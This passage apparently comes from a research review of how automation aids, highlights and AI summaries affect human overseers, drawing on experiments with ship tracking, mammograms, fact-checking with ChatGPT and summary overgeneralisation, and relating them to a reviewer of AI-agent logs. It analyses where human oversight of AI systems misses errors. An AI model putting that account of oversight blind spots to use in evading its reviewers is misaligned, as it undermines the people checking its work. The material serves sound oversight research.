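This matches the value in the meta-analysis. Averaged over experiments, the results were:

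| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average τ | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance with working automation | 16 | +0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance, worse performance after a failure and lower situation awareness. The evidence for the improvement is much stronger than the evidence for the two declines. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, and two-tailed tests would give about 0.06 for performance after a failure and 0.10 for situation awareness. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure, five found that it was worse with more automation, three found roughly no relation and one found that it was better. Two reports by Lorenz and colleagues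 found opposite relations, of −0.33 and +0.33.

Ranks also leave out the size of each effect. A statistically significant delay of one second counts as much as a crash, and a large difference in a small experiment counts as no difference if it is not significant. An average τ of −0.337 therefore does not mean that operators lose a third of their skill.

To find where along the scale the drawbacks arise, the meta-analysts looked at six experiments that compared automation that only collected and analysed information with automation that also selected actions. The average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The meta-analysts concluded that operators become much more vulnerable once the machine chooses the action. They link this to the generation effect, in which people remember better what they have produced themselves. An operator who has to choose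 an action must keep thinking about the state of the system.

The figure of −0.90 is less decisive than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and the same three researchers ran both. In one of them, the life-support experiment described above, this performance declined only when the aid carried out actions, not when it began to recommend them. The safest reading is that serious declines arise somewhere beyond the stage where automation analyzes information, although the exact point is uncertain.

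### What the results imply for evidence gathering

The clearest harms in these simulations came when the machine took over decisions or actions. The simulations give little support to the simple claim that people lose track of a system whenever a machine gathers their evidence. If the same holds for reviewing AI agents, Paul should be at less risk when a program picks out logs for him to judge than when it proposes suspending the agent and he only has to approve.

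Automated information can still do harm when it is wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was right, but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong, even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. The aid that recommended a response did more harm, but the one that only located the ice did some too.

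These experiments also mostly test automated analysis rather than acquisition. The meta-analysis puts both on the same side of its boundary, so its comparison can't be used to separate the effects of a program that selects logs from those of one that interprets them. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, even the least automated aid gave a finished diagnosis. Operators still had to collect any further readings themselves, but they could open all of them. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to the logs that Paul's filter withholds, which he can't see unless he looks for them.

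*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) comes closer to automating acquisition. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulator in which they had to keep the aircraft on track, monitor its systems and attack targets. In one condition, they did everything by hand. In another, a computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. In a third, the computer also chose and released the weapon. Tracking errors were higher in the manual condition than in the other two. Help with finding targets apparently left the pilots more attention for flying, but this result does not show whether they became worse at finding targets themselves.

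### Expert operators and the dispute over levels

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such results carry over to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used people other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning list these four together with a later experiment of their own:

| Participants and task | Routine performance (τ) | Return-to-manual performance (τ) | Situation awareness (τ) |
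|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing drones | −0.82 | Not reported | 0 |
| Military personnel supervising several drones | 0 | Not reported | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Licensed nuclear plant operators | 0 | Not reported | +1 |

Even this list overstates the evidence from experts, because the personnel who routed drones were working outside their field. The values show no consistent trend. In the nuclear experiment, which used a full-scale simulator, situation awareness rose as operating procedures became more automated, the opposite of the overall trend in the meta-analysis.

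These results weaken any general rule based on the 18 experiments, but they don't show that experts recover well. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured return-to-manual performance. It found no relation, but it was small and could have missed one.

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, who had defended levels of automation. By their account, he accepts that individual experiments conflict and that research should move towards the problems designers face in real operating environments. He still considers the levels handy and thinks designers should keep them until something better is available. He wants finer-grained models, which he expects to predict performance better. He cites the standard scale for driving automation published by SAE, an engineering society, as evidence that practitioners find levels useful.

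Jamieson and Skraaning answer that more detail will not help if the concept is faulty. Several airlines based policies on a fixed ladder of levels but later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not form a ladder. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did.

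Their criticism applies mainly to using one scale to predict performance across many kinds of work. It does not undermine findings that don't depend on ranking the aids, such as looking without seeing. That finding still needs to be tested with experienced operators, because students with a few hours of training may read a display less attentively or know it less well.

### Presenting data or interpretations

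A machine that supports diagnosis can pass on its data, its conclusion or several possible conclusions. *Data or interpretations* (Müller, Gögel and Bönsel, 2020) compared these options in a computer-based task about faults in a packaging machine. One group saw only sensor data, a second saw only the most likely interpretation, and a third saw the sensor data and three possible interpretations. Participants could inspect further measurements before answering, one of which revealed the cause.

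Participants given only sensor data worked inefficiently. Those also given one interpretation checked the measurements thoroughly and were still the fastest when the interpretation was correct. When it was wrong, they took three times as long as participants who had only the data. The wrong interpretation apparently misled them, and they needed time to recover. Complacency does not explain the delay, because they had kept checking the measurements.

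The group with three interpretations was almost as fast as the group with one correct interpretation, so Müller and colleagues favour offering several. However, one of the three was always correct, so the experiment does not show what happens when the true cause is missing from the list. The researchers also found that highly processed information prevented people from learning about the causes of faults. This is more relevant to pattern detection than the speed of a single diagnosis, because people can apply what they learn about causes to later cases. Similarly, an accurate summary might speed up Paul's review of each job while teaching him little about the agent.

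The layout of the evidence can matter too. *Putting It All Together* compared three ways of integrating related information on the displays of a simulated power plant, by placing it closer together in space or time. People detected faults fastest with a low level of integration, but detecting a fault is a different task from finding its cause. *Display integration enhances information sampling and decision making in automated fault management* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and Parasuraman, 2002) reported a benefit from integration in a simulated spaceflight task. More integration therefore does not help with every task, and a display designed for quick detection may not be the best one for diagnosis.

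### Waiting for the next decision

Supervisors of reliable automation spend much of their time waiting. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to study the effects of this waiting in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified cockpit display on which altitude, speed, heading and flap position fluctuated slightly. Now and then, the autopilot made a larger change. Participants had to judge whether this change was correct, meaning in the same direction as the previous large change, or an error, meaning in the opposite direction. They were therefore looking for a relation between two events, but the experimenters had told them which relation to look for.

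The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. Participants responded more slowly after longer waits. If the statistical model used seconds for both times, the estimate implies that responses were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest wait than after the shortest. Accuracy averaged 90%, with no credible sign that longer waits reduced it. But the analysis left out trials in which the participant gave no answer, about a tenth of the total. In some of these, the participant may never have noticed the change, which is the kind of failure that matters most in oversight.

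Participants' eye behavior differed between waiting and fatigue. After a longer wait, they moved their eyes less often and looked at each point for longer, which Ficarella and colleagues interpret as disengagement from the task. Over the 90-minute session, participants blinked more often and for longer, which the researchers interpret as declining vigilance, although responses did not become slower.

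A program that used eye movements to predict whether the next response would be fast or slow was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is too inaccurate to tell when an individual supervisor has stopped paying attention. The experiment also had no group that controlled the aircraft by hand, so it shows an effect of waiting during supervision but not the full difference between supervising a system and operating it.

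## Visual search and tracking with automated highlighting

A program can help someone watch a crowded screen by recording where everything has been and leaving the judgment to the viewer. It can also suggest an answer by marking the object that matters most. Researchers at Colorado State University tested both kinds of help in a ship-tracking task. The task uses perceptual material and measures pattern detection, because no single movement shows that a ship is hostile.

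### Hunting and shadowing

In *Detection of Hostile Intent by Spatial Movements*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2021) tested how well people can infer hostile intentions from ships' movements without help. Accuracy was around 60% and fell as the movements became more random. In *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions* (2022), the same group tested two ways of making the task easier.

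In the standard version, the participant steers one ship on a screen with six others. Each time she moves up, down, left or right, the other ships also take a step. One of the six is hostile and either hunts or shadows her ship. A hunting ship takes whichever step brings it closest to hers, and a shadowing ship copies her step, so the distance between them stays about the same. Of the other five, three head for invisible points and two patrol along rectangles. About a quarter of all the ships' steps are random. After 5 to 35 moves, she names the hostile ship and says whether it was hunting or shadowing. A random guess would be right one time in twelve.

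Any one step has several possible explanations. If she moves right and ship 4 also moves right, ship 4 may be shadowing her, or its patrol may happen to run that way. If she turns several times and it turns with her each time, coincidence becomes unlikely. Like the active students in the antenna task, she produces evidence through her own moves, but she also has to remember the steps of six ships and compare them with hers.

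### A display that preserves the evidence

The first form of help was a history trail, a line of dots showing a ship's last nine positions. With trails on, the screen showed 63 past positions, nine for each of seven ships, without any assessment of them. The trails only repeated positions that had already appeared on the screen, so they added no information for someone who could remember them all.

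In the first experiment, 33 people each completed 18 trials with trails and 18 without. Trails raised their accuracy from 57% to 66%, which still left them wrong about a third of the time. They made about the same number of moves in both conditions (15.5 and 15.8), so the trails helped them make better use of the same amount of evidence. Patton and colleagues think this is because participants could see the paths instead of having to remember them.

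Hunting ships that started far away remained hard to spot because they can approach with only slight changes of heading, which makes them look like ordinary traffic. Accuracy dropped sharply with distance for hunting ships but hardly changed for shadowing ships. Trails helped with distant ships too, but the researchers found no sign that the trails helped more with distant hunters than with distant shadowers.

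A second experiment, with another 33 people, varied the number of other ships as well as the trails. The reported average accuracy was 58% with three ships and 47% with six. Guessing is easier with three ships, so the researchers subtracted the guessing rate before testing the difference, and accuracy was still higher with three ships. It is unclear whether the reported averages already include this correction. If they don't, the corrected gap is only about 3 points.

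Trails helped about equally with three ships and with six. Patton and colleagues suggest that extra ships make it harder to find a suspect, while trails mainly help people decide whether the suspect is hunting or shadowing. The error rates fit this explanation poorly. In the first experiment, participants who found the right ship named the right behaviour 92% of the time, so they found the right ship but named the wrong behaviour on only about 5% of all trials. Unless nearly all of those errors occurred without trails, the trails must also have helped people find the ship.

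The researchers also suggest that a radar display could dim ships that an algorithm has judged harmless. This would work like Paul's filter, and the second experiment shows only the benefit of such a filter, because the hostile ship was always among the three that remained. A real program would sometimes dim the wrong ship. Suppose the averages of 58% and 47% are uncorrected, and that operators never find a hostile ship once it has been dimmed. If the program leaves the hostile ship visible with probability f, dimming helps when

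f × 0.58 > 0.47, so f > 0.81

A program that dimmed the hostile ship more than about one time in five would do more harm than good.

### A highlight that points to an answer

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) replaced the trails with an aid that did much of the comparing. It counted how many of each ship's steps matched what a hunter would have done and how many matched what a shadower would have done. From the sixth move onwards, it turned the ship with the highest count yellow, updating its choice after every move. All the ships stayed on the screen, but the colour marked the aid's conclusion about them. In the four-stage framework described earlier, the aid therefore both directed attention and automated analysis.

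The researchers analysed data from 126 people recruited online. Each person completed 8 trials without the aid, 16 with it, and 2 more without it. Accuracy rose from roughly 50% in the first block to 75% with the aid. Participants also decided sooner, averaging about 16 moves with the aid and 20 without it.

The aid alone picked the right ship 87% of the time, which was better than participants scored when using it. Part of the gap arose because participants also had to name the behaviour, which they did correctly on 93% of the trials where they had found the right ship. Someone who always chose the yellow ship and named behaviours equally well would have scored about 81%, so participants lost an estimated 6 points by overruling the aid.

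Participants may also have lost some accuracy by stopping early. The aid's choice depended on the participant's moves as well as those of the other ships. If the participant moved in the same direction as a patrolling ship for long enough, the aid could wrongly identify the patrol as a shadower. When the researchers simulated participants with simple movement strategies, the aid's accuracy levelled off at 94% after about 24 moves. By stopping at 16, participants gave both themselves and the aid less evidence.

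### When the highlight was wrong

Participants chose the yellow ship on 87% of all trials, and on 71% of the trials where it was the wrong ship. The article does not report their accuracy on the latter trials, but it was at most 29%, compared with about 50% without help.

The wrong highlight may not explain all of that difference. The aid was more likely to fail when the participant's moves had produced little useful evidence, so she might have struggled on those trials even without it. A fair test would have people judge the same sequence of movements with a wrong highlight and with no highlight.

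We can treat the participants as overseers of the aid and estimate how well they told its good highlights from its bad ones. Let a be the share of correct highlights they accepted. Since the aid was right on 87% of trials,

0.87 = 0.87 × a + 0.13 × 0.71, so a ≈ 0.89

They therefore objected to 29% of the wrong highlights and about 11% of the right ones. In the terms of signal detection theory,

d′ = z(0.29) − z(0.11) ≈ 0.7

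c = −½ [z(0.29) + z(0.11)] ≈ 0.9

These figures are rough because they come from group averages. They suggest that participants had a limited ability to tell when the aid was wrong and were reluctant to object. Patton and colleagues emphasise that people did not follow the aid blindly. Patton's *Research Projects*, in a later summary of the work, describes a tendency to rely on it too much. The estimates are compatible with both descriptions.

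Every trial had exactly one hostile ship, and the participants knew this. The experiment therefore cannot show whether highlighting one hostile ship would make people overlook a second.

### Giving a reason for the highlight

Half of the participants also saw a sentence explaining the aid's choice. It named the highlighted ship and its behaviour, and gave the number of recent moves that fitted, such as 13 out of 15. The explanation made little difference to anything except trust:

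| | Highlight only | Highlight and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 5.03 | 5.49 |
| Moves per aided trial | 15.1 | 16.5 |
| Agreed with the aid, all trials | 86% | 88% |
| Agreed with the aid when it was wrong | 68% | 74% |
| Correct after the aid was gone | 39% | 50% |

The groups differed significantly only in trust, not in accuracy with the aid. Participants seemed to read the explanation at first, since they paused for 2.3 seconds when it appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the step before.

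Patton and colleagues suggest that the explanation told participants little they could not see for themselves, since they could nearly always name a ship's behaviour once they were looking at the right ship. Participants may also have had too little working memory left to read it. The explanation also gave the count for only one ship, so participants, like Paul with his pile of flagged logs, lacked the numbers they needed for a comparison. A score of 13 out of 15 is strong evidence if the next ship scored 5, but weak evidence if it scored 12.

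Other kinds of explanation may work better. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately. The ship experiment shows only that one kind of explanation did not help with one demanding task.

### After the aid disappears

Participants did slightly but significantly worse in the last two trials than in the first eight. The averages in the table imply about 45% correct, compared with roughly 50% at the start. They should have improved if the aid had taught them to recognise hostile behaviour. Because the aid was usually right, they could have learned what hunting or shadowing looked like by watching the yellow ship.

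This looks like an out-of-the-loop effect, but two trials per person are not much evidence. Participants may also have kept their ability to judge evidence but become used to collecting less of it, which could explain part of the decline. They made about 17 moves in the last two trials, compared with an average of 20 across all unaided trials, and people who made more moves tended to be more accurate. Another experiment could separate these explanations by requiring the same number of moves before and after the aid.

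A longer practice period without the aid would also help. No group in the experiment worked unaided throughout, so we don't know how much people would have improved over the same 24 trials without the aid. If practice alone would have made them better, comparing the final trials with the first block understates what they lost by using the aid.

### Trails and highlights compared

The highlight raised accuracy by about 25 points, and the trails raised it by 9. These results come from different groups of people, and no experiment in the series compares the two aids directly, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the highlight helped more while it worked.

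Its advantage depends on how often it is right. On the figures above, participants were correct about 83% of the time when the highlight was right and at most 27% of the time when it was wrong. If R is the share of trials on which it is right, their overall accuracy is at most

0.83 × R + 0.27 × (1 − R)

When R is about 0.70, this equals the 66% that people achieved with trails. If participants are never correct when the highlight is wrong, R has to be about 0.80 to match trails. A highlight that is right less than 70% of the time would therefore probably be less useful than plain trails, unless people learned to follow it less often. Trails don't have this problem, as long as the positions they show are accurate.

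Trails also leave the viewer to compare movements herself, which plausibly gives her more practice at it. The 2022 experiments did not test this, because they did not measure performance after a period of using trails. The series also did not test a display with both aids. Highlighting one ship and showing trails for all of them might let people find a suspect quickly and then check whether another ship fits the evidence better.

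An experiment with chess players gives some reason to worry about aids that supply an answer. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* (INSEAD Knowledge) describes games in which an AI tool sometimes revealed the best move and sometimes only told the player that the position was critical. Revealing the move helped immediately, but performance declined over the moves that followed. A player who is given a good move still has to understand the position it leads to. Similarly, an operator who names the right ship because it is highlighted in yellow may not know what to expect from it next.

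### Highlighting single targets

A marked target is easier to check than a yellow ship because the reviewer can look directly at the target, whereas checking the ship requires reconstructing its movements over many steps. But looking more closely will help little if the reviewer does not know what a tumour looks like.

Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, tested this with 55 psychology students who learned to classify mammograms as cancerous or normal. For some images, a red circle above the mammogram meant that an algorithm had judged it cancerous. The students knew that this cue was right 70% of the time. The experiment tested advice about a whole image rather than guidance about where to search, because the circle did not mark a location within the mammogram.

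On easy images, students were about 89% correct, and the cue raised their accuracy by only 2 points. They could usually see when the cue was wrong. On hard images, the cue raised their accuracy by 13 points to 59%, still well below the 70% they could have reached by always following it.

The improvement does not show that the cue helped students see cancer. Of the images with a cue, 70% were cancerous, so simply answering "cancer" more often would raise the score. Someone who learned nothing from the pictures and answered "cancer" for a share x of them would be correct on

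0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x

This gives 59% when x is about 0.72. Liang and colleagues found no sign that individual students answered at random in this way, but a lower criterion for saying "cancer" could still explain some of the gain.

A more serious problem for oversight is that students might miss cancers on images without a cue. In a block of 80 images, 40 showed cancer, and the cue appeared on 28 of these and on 12 normal images. The 40 images without a cue therefore included 12 cancers and 28 normal images. Students who took the lack of a cue as a sign that an image was normal would often be right, but they would be more likely to miss those 12 cancers. The researchers could not tell whether students did this, and their main comparison covers only the images with a cue. Half of the images showed cancer, a much higher share than in routine breast screening.

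In baggage screening, an aid's misses and false alarms are separate events, whereas in the ship task every wrong highlight marked a harmless ship and left the hostile one unmarked. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* varied the two kinds of error in a simulated screening task with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Earlier findings had suggested that an aid's false alarms harm human performance more than its misses do, but this experiment found no evidence of that. Designers therefore cannot assume that an aid that flags less and misses more will harm performance less.

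Wrong cues can affect even simple judgments. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants identified the shape of a stimulus and processed the information more efficiently with valid cues than with invalid ones. The gain was larger on difficult judgments when each block had only one kind of aid, but it was less apparent when reliable aid, unreliable aid and no aid came in random order. An aid may be easier to use well when its reliability stays the same for a while.

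### Help that arrives automatically or on request

Letting reviewers decide when to consult an aid is one way to keep them from relying on it too much. They could form their own view first and save the aid for difficult cases. But they may not know which cases are difficult, or may stop collecting evidence too soon.

The ship researchers tried to prevent this through training. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), participants first had to collect a large amount of evidence and use a machine-learning aid. They then chose how much evidence to collect and when to turn on the aid. They collected less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required, but still did better than on unaided trials.

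Patton and colleagues conclude that early experience of a good strategy can improve later decisions. The comparison with unaided trials does not establish this, because the aid might have produced the same improvement without the training. A stronger test would give a second group the same freedom to use the aid but no training. The result does show that requiring people to collect evidence thoroughly for a while does not make them keep doing so once they have a choice.

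Liang and colleagues studied requests more closely, using a task in which students judged whether the coherently moving dots on a screen were drifting left or right. Each display was a single target. In their second experiment, 162 students could press a key to request an arrow from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time, but each request added a one-second delay. Without help, students did much better than the algorithm on easy displays but were close to guessing on hard ones. The best strategy was to request the arrow on every hard display and never on an easy one.

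Students partly followed this strategy. They requested the arrow on just 8% of easy displays, but they also requested it on only 30% to 40% of hard ones, depending on their training. Those who had practised on hard displays requested it more often, probably because they had learned how badly they did without it.

| Share correct | Student's own decision | After requesting the arrow |
|---|---|---|
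| Easy displays | 95% | 83% |
| Hard displays | 59% | 67% |

The rows do not isolate the effect of the advice, because students chose when to ask for it. When a student asked for help on an easy display, the display had probably confused her. But some students may have asked on easy displays to test the algorithm, since they already knew the answer and could check the arrow against it.

Telling students the best strategy had little effect on how often they used the algorithm. In a third experiment, with 65 students, one group read that they could get 70% of the hard displays right by using the algorithm on them. They requested it on 56% of hard displays, compared with 47% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Liang and colleagues suggest that some students in these experiments wanted to practise and saw the algorithm as a last resort. Practising would be a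 reasonable way to acquire a skill, even if it is a poor way to maximise the immediate score, but the students barely improved at the hard displays.

Once students had asked for advice on a hard display, they usually took it. Average agreement was at least 83% in every group, even when the arrow was wrong. On easy displays, they were much better at rejecting wrong arrows. Letting students request advice therefore concentrated it on the displays where they were least able to check it. If Paul asks for a program's advice only on logs he cannot understand, he will rarely be able to tell when it is wrong.

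Automatic advice did not produce clearly different results. In an earlier version of the dot task, with 32 students, the arrow appeared without a request on some displays, and accuracy on hard displays with an arrow was 60%. When students had to request the arrow, accuracy on all hard displays was 61%. They gained more from each piece of advice but usually did not request it. The comparison is loose, because the automatic arrow always pointed left and the researchers did not randomly assign students to the two versions.

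*Is it auto or manual?* describes two more experiments with the dots. When people could request advice, raising its accuracy from 70% to 80% led them to ask more often on easy displays, where they were already right about 95% of the time. When the advice loaded automatically, a shorter wait (1.8 seconds instead of 2.8) led people to look at it and disagree with it more often. Response times showed at least two groups of users. One quickly agreed with the advice, while the other made an effort to combine it with what they saw. Only the second group was doing much oversight, and an average for all users would not show this difference.

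Having to wait for help also distorts people's choices in other tasks. In an online experiment with 508 people, *To Use or Not to Use* found that some gave up on useful help from generative AI too early, while others waited too long for it. Giving people control over explanations has no clear benefit. Tatasciore and colleagues found that operators who could choose how much explanation to see were no more accurate than those with a fixed setting.

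A system can also suggest that automation take over and let the person decide. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* compared this with having the computer impose the automation. Participants performed significantly better during automated periods when the computer had only suggested the change. They also did better when the automation acquired information than when it made decisions. The study found no evidence that either effect depended on the other.

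## Documents searched and summarised by AI

An ordinary search engine returns a list of documents for the user to read, while a chatbot can search and condense what it finds into a few paragraphs. This is roughly the difference between the trails and the yellow highlight in the ship task, except that the material is symbolic. Most experiments with such material measure what people learn about a topic or whether they can judge a single claim. Very few measure whether readers notice a pattern spread over several documents.

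### Learning from links or from a summary

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested whether people learn less deeply from a chatbot's answer than from web pages. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the first four in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*.

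In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. One group researched the subject with Google and the other with ChatGPT, and then everyone wrote advice. The groups may have read different facts, so any difference between them could have come from the facts rather than the summary. The second experiment, with 1,979 people, removed this problem. Each participant typed one query, but everyone received the same content, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In the third experiment, both groups used Google, one with ordinary search results and the other with Google's AI Overview.

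People who read summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and more similar to one another's, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. The differences persisted when the summaries came with live web links. In a release from his university, NMSU, Yun attributes them to summaries removing the work of comparing and combining sources, which traditional search requires.

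None of these measures shows how much participants knew. Someone who learned the same facts from a clear summary in half the time might also report less effort and write less. Hedrih also points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Self-reports can also suggest more learning than took place. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study of undergraduates in which ChatGPT users reported more cognitive engagement but did worse on tests than students who used traditional study methods.

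The similarity of the advice may matter most for oversight. If ten reviewers read the same summary and take the same few points from it, the other nine add little to the first. An organisation that hires several reviewers to catch each other's omissions would then get less protection than it expects.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested more directly how people perform once AI help is removed. In its third experiment, 104 people did five reading-comprehension problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, then three more without it. Another 97 people formed a control group. The paper presents the result, together with those of its fraction experiments, as convergent evidence that AI help harms later unaided work. The experiment resembles the return-to-manual tests in simulated control rooms, but the aid was an assistant that could help with the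 answers, not a summary of documents.

### Checking a claim with passages or an explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens when the AI's account is wrong. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since overtaken. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements to fool others, such as that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia, so participants had to combine facts, but they were still checking one specific claim at a time.

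One group saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs a search program found in Wikipedia. A third saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT wrote from those paragraphs. People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They took 1.0 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.5 with the paragraphs.

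The averages hide a large difference between claims that ChatGPT judged correctly (78% of them) and claims that it got wrong:

| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

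With a wrong explanation, people did worse than with no evidence at all. They rejected 35% of the wrong verdicts and 13% of the right ones. In the terms of signal detection theory,

d′ = z(0.35) − z(0.13) ≈ 0.7

This is about the same as the estimate for people judging the yellow highlight in the ship task. The match may be a coincidence, since the tasks and participants differed and both figures come from group averages, but text did not make the machine's mistakes easy to spot.

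When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then listed facts that supported it. A model that writes more coherently would contradict itself less often, so its remaining errors could be harder to catch.

Si and colleagues found that explanations for both sides helped participants when ChatGPT's single verdict was wrong, but hindered them when it was right. Showing participants the passages and the explanation at the same time was no better overall than showing the passages alone, and it took 2.7 minutes per claim. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes students drafting an answer with AI and then verifying it with a search engine, an order that Si and colleagues did not test.

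People who read the passages also depended on a search program. It found every necessary sentence for 81.5% of claims and none for 7%. Its misses tended to occur together. If they had been independent and each claim had needed exactly two sentences, the program would have missed both for only about 1.6% of claims. Readers were much less accurate when some of the evidence was missing.

### The case for reading summaries

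At the speeds measured in this experiment, a person with an hour could check about 59 claims using explanations and get about 44 right, or check about 24 using passages and get about 17 right. The person using explanations would also make about 15 mistakes instead of about 6. Whether the faster method is better depends on what happens to claims that nobody checks. It is better if an unchecked claim is as dangerous as one that a reviewer has wrongly approved.

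More accurate models strengthen this case. Let R be the share of verdicts that are right. If people responded to each kind of verdict as they did in 2023, their accuracy would be

explanation: 0.87 × R + 0.35 × (1 − R)

passages: 0.79 × R + 0.54 × (1 − R)

Explanations and passages lead to equal accuracy when R is about 0.70. At an R of 0.95, people would be correct 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages. However, people given explanations would still accept about two-thirds of the wrong verdicts, and they might check even less once they learned that errors were rare. An overseer whose job is to find the model's errors should give more weight to the 35% of wrong verdicts that people catch than to their average accuracy.

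Other evidence suggests that summaries can help people understand a subject. *ReLay* (2026) compared interactive AI-generated summaries with plain-language summaries written by people. The 50 participants showed a comprehension gain with the interactive version, even though its summaries were shorter (285 words on average, compared with 398). Participants who sent more messages did not gain more. Both versions were summaries, so the comparison does not show whether either was better than the original. *The calculator analogy* reviews four meta-analyses from 2025 that found generally positive effects of language models on learning, but these covered many kinds of educational use.

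It is less clear that people use the time they save to cover more material. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied browsing in natural settings and found that language model use was associated with greater individual exploration. This may simply be because curious people are more likely to use chatbots. Gholami and colleagues also report that about 60% of Google searches now end without a click to an external site, so many people seem to stop at the results page.

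The questions people ask also limit what a chatbot shows them. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, 374 people made investment decisions with real incentives, using a search engine, a chatbot or no information source. The paper reports that language models strengthened confirmation-seeking. If Ines asks a chatbot for documents that support her suspicion, she may cover many more documents and still miss those that count against it, repeating the biased sampling in the antenna task at a faster pace.

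### Conclusions broader than the source

A summary can also distort a document without stating anything obviously false. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: a statement about a certain group of patients becomes one about patients in general, a past-tense description of what happened in one study is put in the present tense, or a finding becomes a recommendation.

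Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20% already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The summaries by most models contained them far more often. The table shows the share for a plain request and for a request that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
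| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for three of these four models. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Reducing the randomness of the output to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

People who write summaries don't necessarily make the same mistake. For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. Odds grow faster than percentages, so broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common. Among the medical abstracts, for example, a rise from 20% to 65% multiplies the percentage by 3.25 but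 the odds by more than seven.

These figures measure changes in wording, some of which are harmless. One abstract said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats of a certain kind, and a summary said that it "does not" increase them, which would mislead few readers. Another case is more serious. An abstract said that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients but left out the doses, the result for body mass and the duration, so a reader would have no reason to ask about its effects after 26 weeks.

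The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But most of the newer models in the study overgeneralised more than the older ones, so the problem may persist in later models. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* similarly found that ChatGPT's summaries captured the main points about as well as human ones, but had higher odds of falling into a worse error category.

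Readers can add to the distortion. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2025) discusses unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which can lead people to overgeneralise, especially when different audiences interpret them differently. One reader may take the sentence to mean that statins help most patients, and another that they help some.

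### How a dropped qualifier hides a pattern

For a single document, a lost detail makes the conclusion too broad. Across many documents, it can remove the only thing they have in common. Suppose Paul also reviews maintenance reports from 60 pumping stations, and one of them contains this sentence:

> The pump lost pressure once in March, on a night below freezing.

A program condenses it to "The pump occasionally loses pressure." The summary captures the main point, and nobody who read only this report would miss the weather. But suppose that 12 of the 60 stations each report one such failure, and all 12 happened on freezing nights, although only a quarter of the nights in March were that cold. If cold had nothing to do with the failures and the nights were independent, the chance of this would be

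(1/4)^12 ≈ 1 in 17 million

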